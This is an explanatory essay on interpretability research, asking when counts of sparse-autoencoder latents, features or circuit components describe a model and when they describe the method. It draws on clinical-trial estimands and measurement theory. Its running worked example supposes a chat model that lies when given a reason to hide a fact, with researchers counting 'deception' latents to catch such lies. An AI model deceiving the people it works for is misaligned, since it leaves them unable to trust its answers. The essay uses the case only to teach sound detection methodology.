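# When a count from an interpretability method describes the model and when it describes the method

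## What interpretability methods count, and three ways to read the result

Interpretability research studies what information a trained neural network represents and what steps of computation lead from an input to an output. Many of its methods produce a count, such as the number of features in one layer of a language model, the number of concepts active while the model processes a word, or the number of components in a circuit that carries out a task. Some of these counts measure the model. Others describe the model only as a particular method represents it, and a few would have been much the same whichever model the researcher had studied.

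### Activations, features, latents and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, which its layers update in turn. The numbers that the network computes between input and output are called activations, and the list that the layers update is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the concepts a model is ready to put into words, describes the stream as "a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to". Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the stream after any layer equals the token's starting values plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

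An activation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. It is not obvious what to count in such a space. The easiest units to count would be the parts the architecture supplies: neurons (the single units inside a layer), attention heads (the units that move information between tokens) or whole layers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reviews why these make poor units. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread over several layers.

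Researchers have therefore turned to directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space and an activation h is roughly a weighted sum of such directions: h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … . The superposition hypothesis adds that a model stores far more of these directions than it has dimensions, by letting them overlap slightly. If this is right, d is not an upper limit on the number of features, and nothing else in the architecture determines that number. Barez and colleagues treat both ideas as hypotheses that hold in some settings. They list representations that are not linear, and they note that neurons with several meanings can arise without superposition.

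The usual tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the d numbers of an activation into a much longer list that is mostly zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each entry that is not zero. The list of directions is the dictionary, and one entry of it is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", which runs ahead of the evidence: for Barez and colleagues, a feature has to predict the presence of a concept and also have a causal influence on the behaviour that goes with it. Training in the standard design minimises

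(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the coefficients),

where the researcher picks λ, and a larger λ forces more entries to zero. Another common design, the top-k autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries. In both designs the researcher also picks the length of the dictionary, normally as a multiple of d.

Another line of work studies circuits. Researchers represent a model's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph said to produce a given behaviour. The nodes may be attention heads and layers, or latents from a dictionary. To find out which nodes matter, researchers ablate them, which means overwriting their outputs with zeros or an average value, for example, and check whether the behaviour changes. The size of a circuit is the number of nodes or edges left after researchers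 discard those that seem to make no difference.

### A count depends on a model and a procedure

Statisticians distinguish between an estimand, an estimator and an estimate. The estimand is the quantity one wants to know, such as the average height of adults in a town. The estimator is the method, such as measuring two hundred adults drawn at random and taking the mean. The estimate is the resulting number. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, urge interpretability researchers to adopt the same vocabulary because one word in this field often covers several estimands. Suppose a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model is about to refuse a request. The classifier's accuracy is evidence of how much information about refusal the layer contains. How the output would change if someone altered that information is a separate estimand, and "the layer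 represents refusal" could refer to either.

For counts, it helps to write the number as N(M, p), where M is the model and p is the procedure. The procedure covers everything that turns a model into a number:

- the inputs, meaning the texts on which the researcher runs the model, and how many of them;
- the method, such as one design of sparse autoencoder, and the part of the network to which the researcher applies it;
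- the settings, among them dictionary size, sparsity level, thresholds and type of ablation;
- the random seed, which fixes such things as the autoencoder's starting weights;
- the counting rule, for instance "count a latent if it is above zero at least once in a million tokens".

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much goes into p. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer they examined, using 100 million tokens from the RedPajama text collection. They set the dictionary to 64 times the width of the residual stream and kept the 32 largest latents at each token. Choices like these can settle a count outright. For a stream 1,000 numbers wide, the dictionary has 64,000 entries whatever the network computes, and at most 32 latents can be active at a token.

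### Three readings of the number

N(M, p) may estimate a semantic quantity, meaning a quantity of the model that can be defined without naming any procedure. The obvious candidate is the number of concepts the model represents. On this reading, the procedure is only an instrument, as a tape measure is for height, and two sound procedures should agree apart from error.

The count may instead be the value of a procedure-relative estimand, a quantity whose definition includes the procedure. An example is "the number of latents active on this sentence, under this dictionary, at this threshold". Another dictionary may give a different number, and both numbers can be correct.

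Or the number may come from the procedure alone, in which case p would return it on almost any network. The ceiling of 32 active latents is a clear example. Neither "semantic quantity" nor "procedure-relative estimand" has a settled use in the literature, so a researcher who relies on the distinction has to explain it.

We can arrange the counts in a table with a row for each model and a column for each procedure. Entries along a row agree if the counts measure a semantic quantity, and entries down a column agree if the counts are products of the procedure. Procedure-relative counts vary in both directions, though each cell still holds a definite value. These patterns are evidence but not proof. All the procedures in a row may share the same bias, and a column may agree because the models really are alike in that respect, just as an accurate count of kidneys gives two for most people. A more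 informative comparison runs the same procedure on a null model, which is a system known to lack the structure in question, such as a network with random weights.

All three kinds of quantity can appear in a single experiment. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Mosconi and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model of 2024. That figure is the size of a dictionary, and an autoencoder of the same size on any other network would have just as many entries. Dictionaries usually contain some "dead" entries that never become active on a given body of text, and their number depends on the model's activations as well as on the training. The number of concepts Sonnet represents at that layer is a semantic quantity, if it is well defined at all, and neither of the other numbers can be used to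 estimate it without further argument.

Heap and colleagues give the best reason to consider that an interpretability figure may depend little on what a model has learned. They trained autoencoders on the openly available Pythia models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with their weights replaced by random numbers. They drew 100 latents from each autoencoder, had a language model write an explanation of each latent, and tested whether the explanation helped a language model recognise the tokens on which the latent was active. In many settings, latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones, and both scored well above a control in which the input was noise.

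Heap and colleagues compared scores rather than counts, but a count based on such scores has the same problem, because the number of latents with a good explanation could be large even for a network that has learned nothing. Their result has limits, some of which they raise themselves. The random networks did noticeably worse in the smallest models. In the trained networks, latents from later layers were less tied to single tokens, a trend that did not appear in the random ones. A random network also still performs some computation, even if it only passes on the sparse structure of its input, and an autoencoder may describe that structure correctly.

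A count can still be useful under the procedure-relative reading. For example, a researcher might report that, under dictionary D at threshold t, one sentence activates 41 latents and another activates 58. That statement is true or false, and anyone with the model and the dictionary can check it. As long as p stays fixed, the researcher can compare prompts or follow one prompt from token to token, and the comparison may be exactly what a practical task requires. But the statement does not justify the same claim without the clause about D.

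Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction for sparse autoencoders in general: the evidence shows a basis in which the activations are sparse, but not yet that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present what an autoencoder finds as "one valid approximate decomposition rather than the true features". In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. That share depends on how they ranked verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely by convention.

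### One activation, two counts

Two dimensions are enough to show how one activation can have two counts with nothing wrong in either. Take the activation (1, 1), and a dictionary with two entries, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then

(1, 1) = 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1),

and the count of active entries is two. Now add the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 to the dictionary; dividing by √2 gives it length one, like the others. Then

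(1, 1) = √2 × [(1, 1)/√2],

and the count is one. Both reconstructions are exact. With an error of zero in each case, reconstruction error gives no ground for preferring either count.

Suppose (1, 0) stands for French text and (0, 1) for recipes. On a French recipe, the two-entry dictionary finds two concepts and the enlarged dictionary finds one, "French recipe", even though the model's activation is the same in both cases.

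The autoencoder's training objective favours the diagonal because it penalises large coefficients. The penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for the pair of axes and √2, about 1.41, for the diagonal, so if French recipes are common, an autoencoder with room for the diagonal will tend to learn it. Researchers included the penalty in the hope that sparse descriptions would be easier to interpret. It would favour the diagonal just as much if the model's later layers used the French part and the recipe part separately.

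Even with a fixed dictionary, the count can vary. With all three entries available, if the diagonal has coefficient t and each axis has coefficient 1 − t/√2, the sum is (1, 1) for every t from 0 to √2. Two entries are active at t = 0, one at t = √2, and all three in between. The count therefore depends on something else in the procedure, such as the encoder or a rule like "use as few entries as possible". Counts can also differ between dictionaries of the same size. If the two axes are turned by 45 degrees, to (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, a dictionary of just those two entries gives a count of one instead of two. This matters for the residual stream because, as Barez and colleagues explain, no operation in the network singles out the stream's own axes.

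The same thing happens at full scale in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where the method assigns one direction to every token in the model's vocabulary. This gives more directions than the stream has dimensions, so an activation has many decompositions. The researchers consider only sparse combinations, with a sparsity level k that they call "somewhat arbitrary", and they try several values of k.

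### Why two counts of the same model differ

Sampling error is the most familiar cause. Suppose the activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) occur equally often. Under the two-entry dictionary, the average number of active entries is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.33. A researcher's estimate of that average will typically be off by about 0.09 with a sample of 30 activations, and by about 0.009 with a sample of 3,000.

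Two studies may also have used different settings. If one study adds the diagonal to the dictionary and uses as few entries as possible, the average falls from 1.33 to exactly 1. The gap will remain even after a million activations, because the two averages measure different quantities, each defined by its own procedure.

In other cases, everyone is asking the same question, but the evidence fits several answers. If the question is how many concepts the model holds when its activation is (1, 1), the range of values for t shows that one, two and three are all compatible with perfect reconstruction. More activations of the same kind would not rule out any of these answers. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, and it affects real dictionaries too. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an autoencoder on the same data with a new random seed can produce a substantially different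 set of latents.

Only sampling error shrinks as data accumulate, and statistics offers good tools for handling it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) defines an intervention experiment's score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. It then attaches confidence intervals to the score, including a kind that remains valid when a researcher checks the results as they come in. This gives a procedure-relative estimand a definite target, an estimate and a bound on the sampling error. The bound holds only for that target, and with a different distribution of interventions the interval may converge on a different number.

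In practice, the causes occur together. Circuit discovery commonly relies on causal mediation analysis, which intervenes on a component to measure how much of an effect on the output passes through it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that these scores vary widely between inputs even when computed exactly. Fast approximations add more noise, and small changes in the input data or settings then lead to vastly different circuits. Using more inputs gives a more precise estimate of a component's average score, but it doesn't correct bias in the approximation or determine how high a score must be for the component to count as part of the circuit.

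When the evidence fits several answers, a different kind of evidence helps to decide between them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings that look and weigh the same, though only one is magnetised. Repeated weighing would not tell them apart, but one test with a magnet would.

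## Stating what a count is meant to estimate

The sentence "The model has 12 deception features" leaves out what the researcher measured. One team might find 12 directions that predict when the model is about to lie, and another might find 300 that are active at some point during a lie, without contradicting each other. Medical statisticians had the same problem with phrases like "the effect of the drug", and the guideline they wrote in response applies quite well to counts.

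### Estimands in clinical trials

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and manufacturers agree on common rules for trials, finished the guideline, E9(R1), in November 2019. The FDA issued it as American guidance in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). It sets a fixed order for planning: state the objective, define the estimand, choose an estimator, then run sensitivity analyses, which test the estimator's assumptions while keeping the same estimand. Previously, statisticians often picked a familiar analysis and left readers to infer the estimand from it.

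An estimand in this scheme has five attributes. ICON's *Measuring the impact of ICH E9(R1) on UK research protocols* (2025), an article by a contract-research company, lists them. In an imaginary trial of a blood-pressure drug they would be:

- the treatment condition (one tablet a day, compared with a placebo);
- the population (adults with high blood pressure);
- the endpoint (the change in blood pressure after twelve weeks);
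- the population-level summary measure (the difference between the two group averages);
- the handling of intercurrent events.

Intercurrent events, such as a patient starting a second drug, happen after treatment begins and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist. If two patients end the trial with the same blood pressure but only one took a second drug, their readings are different evidence about the tablet. The trial team can use both readings as they are, or try to estimate what the pressure would have been without the second drug. These are different questions, and enrolling more patients would not make their answers agree.

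The FDA distinguishes such events from missing data. When a trial ends before a patient's outcome occurs, the team lacks a measurement it wanted, and statistical methods can help with the gap. But when a patient switches drugs, the team first has to decide what it wants to know. *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (Fletcher, Wright and colleagues, December 2025) lists topics in the scheme that still need clarification.

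### The parts of a count

A count of something inside a neural network needs six parts:

- the model, meaning the exact weights and the layer or other site within the network;
- the input distribution, meaning the whole range of texts that the count is about, from which the researcher's own texts are a sample;
- the unit counted, such as a neuron, a latent or an attention head;
- the rule for presence, which settles when a unit counts as present on one input;
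- the rule for merging duplicates;
- the summary over inputs, such as a total or an average.

Most of these have a counterpart in a clinical trial. The input distribution corresponds to the population, and the unit and the presence rule together correspond to the endpoint. The merging rule has no counterpart, because two directions in a network can be nearly the same, while patients are separate people. Intercurrent events in a trial also have an equivalent here, which becomes clear when one tries to rewrite a real claim.

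### One claim, rewritten

In the earlier example of the 12 deception features, where all the numbers are invented, "the model" means the residual stream after layer 20 of one named release of a chat model. A version with further training is a different model for this purpose, and another layer may give a different count.

To study deception, the researcher writes prompts that give the model a reason to hide a fact, plus matching prompts that give it none, and collects the replies. In some replies the model will tell the truth although it had a reason to lie, and this is the intercurrent event. The researcher can compare replies by type of prompt, as a trial can compare patients by assigned treatment, and the count will then be about pressure to deceive. Or the researcher can compare replies that contain a lie with replies that do not, and the count will be about lying. Suppose the researcher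 chooses the second comparison.

Someone then has to decide which replies are lies. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, an essay on causal claims about language models, argues that this kind of decision comes before any formal analysis and that no formalism can make it. The essay borrows an example from the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, in which the question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until someone specifies how, and over what period, a person's weight would change. It recommends defining the attribute in ordinary language, having a language model apply the definition, having people check a sample of the labels, and publishing the labelling procedure along with the code. A published definition lets other people reproduce the label or object to it, but it can't guarantee that the label matches what readers understand by deception.

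Once "features" becomes "latents from a particular dictionary D", the estimand is relative to a procedure. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, citing a warning from neuroscience. Researchers could still decode task variables from the population of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons individually selective for those variables. A count of selective neurons would have missed much of the information about the task.

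The researcher also has to define when a latent is present in a reply. One option is to count it as present if its coefficient exceeds a threshold t on at least one token. Another is to count it if setting it to zero makes the model lie less often. With the second rule, the researcher must specify the intervention precisely. In another example from Hu and colleagues, when experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region in zebra finches, singing breaks down at once, but permanent damage to the region causes only a temporary deficit. A count of the regions that song depends on could therefore include or omit this one, depending on the intervention and on how long the experimenter waited.

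The number of groups left after merging similar latents depends on the merging rule. Suppose three latents have directions at 0, 20 and 40 degrees in one plane. Their cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two directions agree, is 0.94 for neighbours and 0.77 for the outer pair. With a cut-off of 0.9, a rule that merges any two similar latents puts all three in one group, because the middle latent links the outer two, while a rule that requires every pair in a group to pass the cut-off leaves two groups.

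That leaves the summary. If three replies activate latents {a, b}, {b, c} and {c, d}, then four latents appear somewhere, two appear in the average reply, and none appears in all three. The total of four would also tend to rise as the researcher collected more replies, so anyone who counts "latents ever active" has to state the number of replies too. A rule based on shares avoids this. For each latent j, let p_j be the share of lying replies in which j is present, and q_j the share of truthful ones. Then

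N = the number of groups, after merging, among latents with p_j ≥ 0.5 and q_j ≤ 0.05.

The shares are defined over the whole input distribution, so N has a definite value before anyone collects a reply, and a sample only estimates that value. With 2,000 lying replies, the estimate of a share near one half is typically off by √(0.25/2000), or about 0.011, so a latent whose true share is 0.49 may pass by chance.

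The claim now reads: "In the residual stream after layer 20 of this release, on prompts of this kind, 12 groups of latents from dictionary D are active in at least half of the lying replies and at most 5% of the truthful ones." A second team can check this, and it no longer implies that another dictionary would also give 12, or that the latents help to produce the lies.

The word "deception" is gone too because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, a label such as "honesty" applies to a latent only relative to the set of examples used to test it. If the honest examples are also the formal ones, the same latent fits "honesty" and "formality" equally well. Only examples that are honest but informal, or formal but dishonest, can separate the two labels.

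### What each family of methods estimates

Researchers seldom write out an estimand this way, but every method has one. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the "asked-for" estimand, which a paper's wording implies, from the "identified" estimand, which the method recovers. They describe two ways in which these can differ.

One problem is that the kind of evidence is too weak. This argument relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which has three rungs. An associational question is whether a latent's activity goes along with lying. An interventional question is whether suppressing the latent changes how often the model lies. A counterfactual question is whether the model would have told the truth in a particular reply if the latent had been inactive. Each rung requires stronger evidence than the one below it, so "the number of deception features" could refer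 to three different numbers even with the same dictionary.

There can also be a gap when the evidence is of the right kind but fits several answers. Showing that changing one set of components alters a behaviour does not rule out that changing another set would do the same.

In an appendix, Joshi and colleagues compare five families of methods by the question researchers use each one to answer and the quantity it produces. The last column of the table below extends the comparison to counts.

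| Family | What researchers use it to claim | What it estimates | What a count of its results measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, e.g. saliency maps | Which parts of the input are responsible for an output | How sensitive the output is to changes around one input, or a part's contribution relative to a chosen baseline | Input parts above a chosen level of sensitivity |
| Probing | That the model encodes a concept | Whether a simple classifier can read the concept from the activations | Readable concepts, among those the researcher tested |
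| Circuit methods | Which components uniquely carry a behaviour | The effect on the output of replacing internal activations | Components whose replacement has a large enough effect |
| Decomposition, e.g. sparse autoencoders | The fundamental units of representation | Factors that satisfy an objective such as sparse reconstruction | Factors that the objective favours at the chosen settings |
| Methods with identifiability results | Particular variables or concepts | Those variables up to a stated equivalence class, if the assumptions hold | Variables that the data or interventions can tell apart |

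A count goes wrong most easily in the probing row. Suppose classifiers can read 40 out of 50 tested concepts from a layer. That number depends on which 50 concepts were tested, and it does not show how many of them the model uses. Joshi and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both cite experiments by Yanai Elazar and others in which the ease of extracting a property did not track its importance to the model's behaviour. Such classifiers can even learn labels assigned at random.

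The last row shows a better-founded count and what it requires. A sparse shift autoencoder learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. If the differences are varied enough, the method is mathematically guaranteed to recover the concepts that vary, apart from their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method cannot separate them, and they would count as one concept where a reader expects two. The guarantee also covers only the representation, so an intervention is needed to test whether the model computes with the recovered concepts.

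### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds a general framework that treats every explanation of a network as an estimate. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis produced "active" brain regions because the neuroscientists had not corrected for the number of tests.

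In this framework, an interpretability task consists of three choices. The researcher chooses a distribution μ of queries, which are the questions about the network that an explanation should answer. A query may concern ordinary running ("what is the activation on this text?") or an intervention ("what would the output be if this activation were zero?"). The researcher also chooses a set ℰ of admissible explanations, such as all dictionaries of a given size, and a discrepancy D, which measures how far an explanation's answer is from the network's. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

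L(e) = average over queries q drawn from μ of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q).

The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in ℰ reaches that minimum, ignoring differences the researcher declared harmless in advance. Familiar scores, such as a classifier's accuracy, fit this pattern. For accuracy, the queries are about labels, ℰ is a set of linear classifiers, and D equals 1 for each mistake.

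In the French recipe example from the previous section, the activation is (1, 1) on a French recipe and (1, 0) on other French text. The admissible explanations are a dictionary with the two axes and a dictionary with only the diagonal. For each query, a dictionary returns the closest activation it can build, and D is the squared distance. If all the queries are about French recipes, both dictionaries have zero risk, so the task is not identifiable and the number of concepts could be two or one.

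Now let a quarter of the queries concern other French text. The axes still give a perfect answer. The nearest point to (1, 0) on the diagonal is (0.5, 0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5, so the diagonal's risk is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The axes have the lower risk, so the count is two. This is an instance of a general rule in the paper. When some explanation in ℰ answers every query exactly, removing queries can enlarge the set of perfect explanations but cannot shrink it, so removing queries cannot make a task identifiable.

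Enlarging ℰ can undo the result. If ℰ also contains the axes turned by 45 degrees, that dictionary rebuilds both activations exactly and ties with the original axes. The evidence then no longer determines which dictionary is the explanation, but it still determines the number of entries, because both dictionaries have two. It does not determine how many entries are active on a French recipe, which is two with the original axes and one with the turned ones. This matches the definition in Joshi and colleagues, where evidence identifies a quantity if the quantity is the same under every explanation that the evidence cannot distinguish.

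The framework separates four ways in which an explanation can fail, and all four apply to counts:

- Estimation error is variation between random seeds, datasets and settings, along with missing corrections for multiple tests.
- Misspecification means that even the best explanation in ℰ fits badly. A count of latents is of limited interest if the dictionary fails to reconstruct much of the activation.
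- Non-identifiability means that incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the recipe example.
- Estimand/claim mismatch means that the researcher measured one quantity and made a claim about another.

If a count changes when the dictionary size is doubled, the change is a sign of trouble only if the estimand, the quantity the count is meant to estimate, is not defined for a particular dictionary size. A researcher therefore cannot classify a discrepancy correctly before stating the estimand.

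An explicit estimand is most useful for preventing mismatch. A count can be precise, come from a dictionary that fits well and have only one possible value, and still measure the wrong thing. According to the paper, comparison with a null model also exposes much of this. In its demonstration, the researchers randomised the weights of BERT, an early transformer, and a simple classifier could still predict sentiment better than chance from the activations on 300 sentences of film reviews. A random network can pass on information that was already in the words, so sentiment may be readable from the activations even though the network has not learned to compute it.

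The paper proposes different remedies for different causes of non-identifiability. Predictive methods such as autoencoders usually suffer from underspecification, where many explanations fit the same data, and a narrower ℰ helps. Causal methods tend to suffer from overdetermination, where several pathways in the network are each enough to produce the behaviour, and richer queries help. When neither remedy works, the researcher should report the whole set of equally good explanations. For a count, that means reporting a range, such as "between one and three".

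The framework lets a researcher choose μ, ℰ and D so that a favourite explanation comes out best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges this and asks only that researchers disclose the choice, so that readers can treat a short list of candidates as an assumption. It also exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

### Whether a target exists without a procedure

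All this makes it possible to state properly a count that is relative to a procedure. Researchers disagree about whether there is also a semantic quantity behind it, meaning the number of concepts the model has regardless of the procedure.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a realist view in *Evaluating Explanations*. They hold that a valid mechanistic explanation must be "ontic", meaning that it refers to real entities within the model. If such entities exist, a count has a target that does not depend on the method used. Their motivating example is a case where two research groups explained the same algorithmic task with contradictory mechanisms, and each explanation looked valid. A realist has to conclude that at least one is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest choosing between rival explanations by explanatory virtues such as simplicity, which they regard as indicators of truth.

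One of their measures of simplicity is parsimony, the number of entities that an explanation posits. In a footnote they admit that it is not always clear what counts as an entity, and that parsimony can treat a highly complex object and a very simple one alike. We therefore need to agree on a unit before we can use parsimony to choose between counts.

Joshi and colleagues start from the ways a researcher can interact with a model. Different interactions reveal different structure, and the evidence identifies only what is common to all the descriptions that a researcher cannot tell apart using those interactions. They compare the descriptions to Cartesian and polar coordinates, which express the same geometry in different numbers. They ask whether researchers who find a "deception feature" have discovered something the model represents or constructed a fiction good enough for prediction and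 steering. In their view, much interpretability research shows that a feature is useful in this way while implying that it is real.

Pragmatists such as Neel Nanda and colleagues, whose position Joshi and colleagues discuss, would judge interpretability by its results on well-chosen practical tasks. On that view, if the number of active deception latents helps an operator catch lies, it doesn't matter whether the model "really" has 12. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports wider use only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test and fail elsewhere. They mention classifiers, built on autoencoder latents, that stopped working when the inputs changed. A pragmatist who wants to rely on a count in new conditions therefore faces the identifiability question too.

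*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position in between. It argues that a network has no single correct explanation, because people want explanations for different purposes. But once the task is set by fixing μ, ℰ and D, finding the best explanation is an objective problem whose answer depends only on the network and the task. Unlike a purely procedure-relative count, this allows two methods to attempt the same task and one to do it worse, because the task doesn't specify the algorithm that searches for the answer.

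Hu and colleagues argue that every inference about a mechanism depends on how the researcher measured it. They cite the physicist Percy Bridgman, who tied the meaning of a concept to the operations that measure it. They say researchers should look for results that hold when conditions change, rather than treat every measurement as equally good. They mention a finding that fits the recipe example: when researchers train several autoencoders independently, the individual features may be unstable while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible.

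A realist can reasonably reply that a model might represent a definite number of concepts even though no present method can determine the number. Joshi and colleagues' own example of the iron filings supports this reply. One filing was already magnetised before anybody brought a magnet near it, even though weighing the filings could not identify it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the point and says that its argument does not require rejecting realism. But a realist who wants to recover the true algorithm still needs evidence that distinguishes it from the alternatives. Identifiability is therefore necessary to justify a claim to have recovered it, even if that claim is true.

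How well the reply works for counts depends on why the evidence falls short. Researchers can read every weight in a neural network and try any intervention. If some experiment that nobody has run would decide between one concept and two, the realist is right that there was a fact to find. But if the two descriptions agree on the result of every possible experiment, nothing further about the network could favour either of them, and the realist would have to fall back on simplicity or on a definition of "concept". Simplicity may not decide the matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which a symmetry of the model turns each of the two simplest explanations into the other. These explanations would have the same number of parts, though, so a realist could still defend the count while giving up the claim that one of the explanations is the right one.

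## Which changes of description must leave a count unchanged

The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary, so a claim about the weather should be true on both scales or false on both. Describing a neural network involves similar arbitrary choices. For example, the order in which a file lists the units of a hidden layer doesn't affect what the network computes, so a count that changed with the order would partly describe the file. Psychologists and statisticians have worked out how to decide which choices are arbitrary, and for networks much of the answer follows from simple algebra.

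### Scales and the changes they permit

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to find out whether human sensation could be measured. Its 19 members still disagreed in their final report of 1940. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, attributed the disagreement to the word "measurement", which he defined broadly as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules. Different rules produce different kinds of scale, and Stevens classified these by which transformations of the values leave the scale usable for its purpose.

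| Scale | Example | Permissible changes | Statistics that survive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football shirts | Any one-to-one relabelling | Number of cases |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any change that keeps the order | Median |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | x′ = ax + b, with a > 0 | Mean |
| Ratio | Length | x′ = ax, with a > 0 | Standard deviation divided by the mean |

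Stevens held that a statistic suits a scale if it remains valid under every change the scale permits. Suppose the minerals in group A have hardness scores of 1, 3 and 8, and those in group B have 2, 4 and 5. Group A has the higher mean (4 against 3.67) but the lower median (3 against 4). Replacing the 8 with a 6 is permissible because it keeps the order of all six minerals, but it gives group A the lower mean (3.33 against 3.67). The medians do not change. Stevens did not want to ban means of ordinal scores, because psychologists often got useful results from them, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

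Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, apply the test to whole statements. They call a numerical statement meaningful if no admissible change of scale alters whether it is true. The definition belongs to representational measurement theory, which treats numbers as representing relations among objects. The standard reference on the theory is the three-volume *Foundations of Measurement* by Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky.

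The claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's is true if the readings are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit. It is false in Celsius, where the same readings are 43.3 and 37.8 and the ratio is 1.15. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. If the maximum goes from 60 to 79 to 99 degrees Fahrenheit over three days, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in either Fahrenheit or Celsius.

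A meaningful statement may be false, as long as it is false on every scale. The definition also doesn't ban particular operations. "January was warmer on average than February" is meaningful, although computing the averages involves adding temperatures. But "Monday's and Tuesday's temperatures add up to more than Wednesday's" is not meaningful. It is true with readings of 1, 2 and 2, but false if the zero point moves up by one degree and the readings become 0, 1 and 1.

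Adding "in Fahrenheit" to the claim about 1.10 removes the ambiguity. Suppes and Zinnes accept the result as an empirical statement, but one "of a very special kind", because it describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. They add that if the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would distinguish the Fahrenheit scale from the Celsius scale. Counts relative to a procedure have much the same status as the Fahrenheit claim.

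### A count needs a unit

Stevens puts counting among the ratio scales, along with length and weight. Suppes and Zinnes put it on a separate scale, the absolute scale, which permits no change to the numbers. Their example is "The number of people now in this room is 7", where nobody has to choose a unit or a zero point.

The disagreement disappears once we specify what is already fixed. A grocer can report 36 eggs or 3 dozen, and a ratio scale permits converting between them. If the unit is fixed as one egg, only 36 is correct. Suppes and Zinnes assume "a given collection of objects", so in their example, what counts as one object is already settled.

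Often, two units of counting have no fixed conversion factor between them. Suppose one shelf holds 3 novels in 10 volumes and another holds 5 novels in 6 volumes. The first shelf has more volumes but fewer novels. Similarly, a researcher who counts latents and one who counts merged groups of latents may disagree about which of two layers has more.

Once the unit is fixed, no change of scale is permissible, so every statement about a count automatically passes Suppes and Zinnes's definition. A useful test therefore has to vary the description of the thing counted, not the numbers. Suppes and Zinnes hint at this in a footnote, where they say their condition may be necessary but not sufficient. They suggest that statements in classical mechanics might also have to remain true in a coordinate system moving at constant velocity relative to the original one.

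Narens and Luce (1986) define a scale's type by the symmetries of the underlying structure, which are the mappings of the structure onto itself that preserve all its relations, so the permissible changes depend on facts about the thing measured. Narens (1981) noted that anyone who picks a scale type makes implicit empirical assumptions about the variable. For a network, we therefore have to find out which changes its structure allows.

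### Results that should change in step

Some results ought to change with the description, provided they change in the right way. Statisticians call an estimator T equivariant under a transformation g if transforming the data and then estimating gives the same answer as estimating and then transforming the estimate:

T(g(x)) = g(T(x)).

The mean is equivariant under a change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 °C have a mean of 20 °C, which converts to 68 °F, and the converted readings of 50, 68 and 86 °F also have a mean of 68 °F. The geometric mean, the cube root of the product of the three readings, is not equivariant. It is 18.2 °C for the Celsius readings, which converts to 64.7 °F, but it is 66.4 °F for the Fahrenheit readings.

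A method that finds feature directions should be equivariant under rotation. If all the activations rotate by 30 degrees, the directions it finds should rotate by 30 degrees too. The number of directions is then invariant under rotation.

### Parameters that keep their meaning when a study grows

A description also changes when researchers add new groups or conditions to a study. McCullagh (2002), in *What is a statistical model?*, argues that inference from a model is possible only if the model extends naturally to everything the inference is about. Prediction, for instance, requires a model that covers future subjects. Grantome, a grants database, has a summary of one of his research grants that describes a field trial with 4 treatments and 7 blocks of land. Restricting the model for the whole trial to some of the blocks must give the model for those blocks. McCullagh calls a parameter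 natural if it behaves consistently under such changes, and holds that inference is meaningful only for natural parameters.

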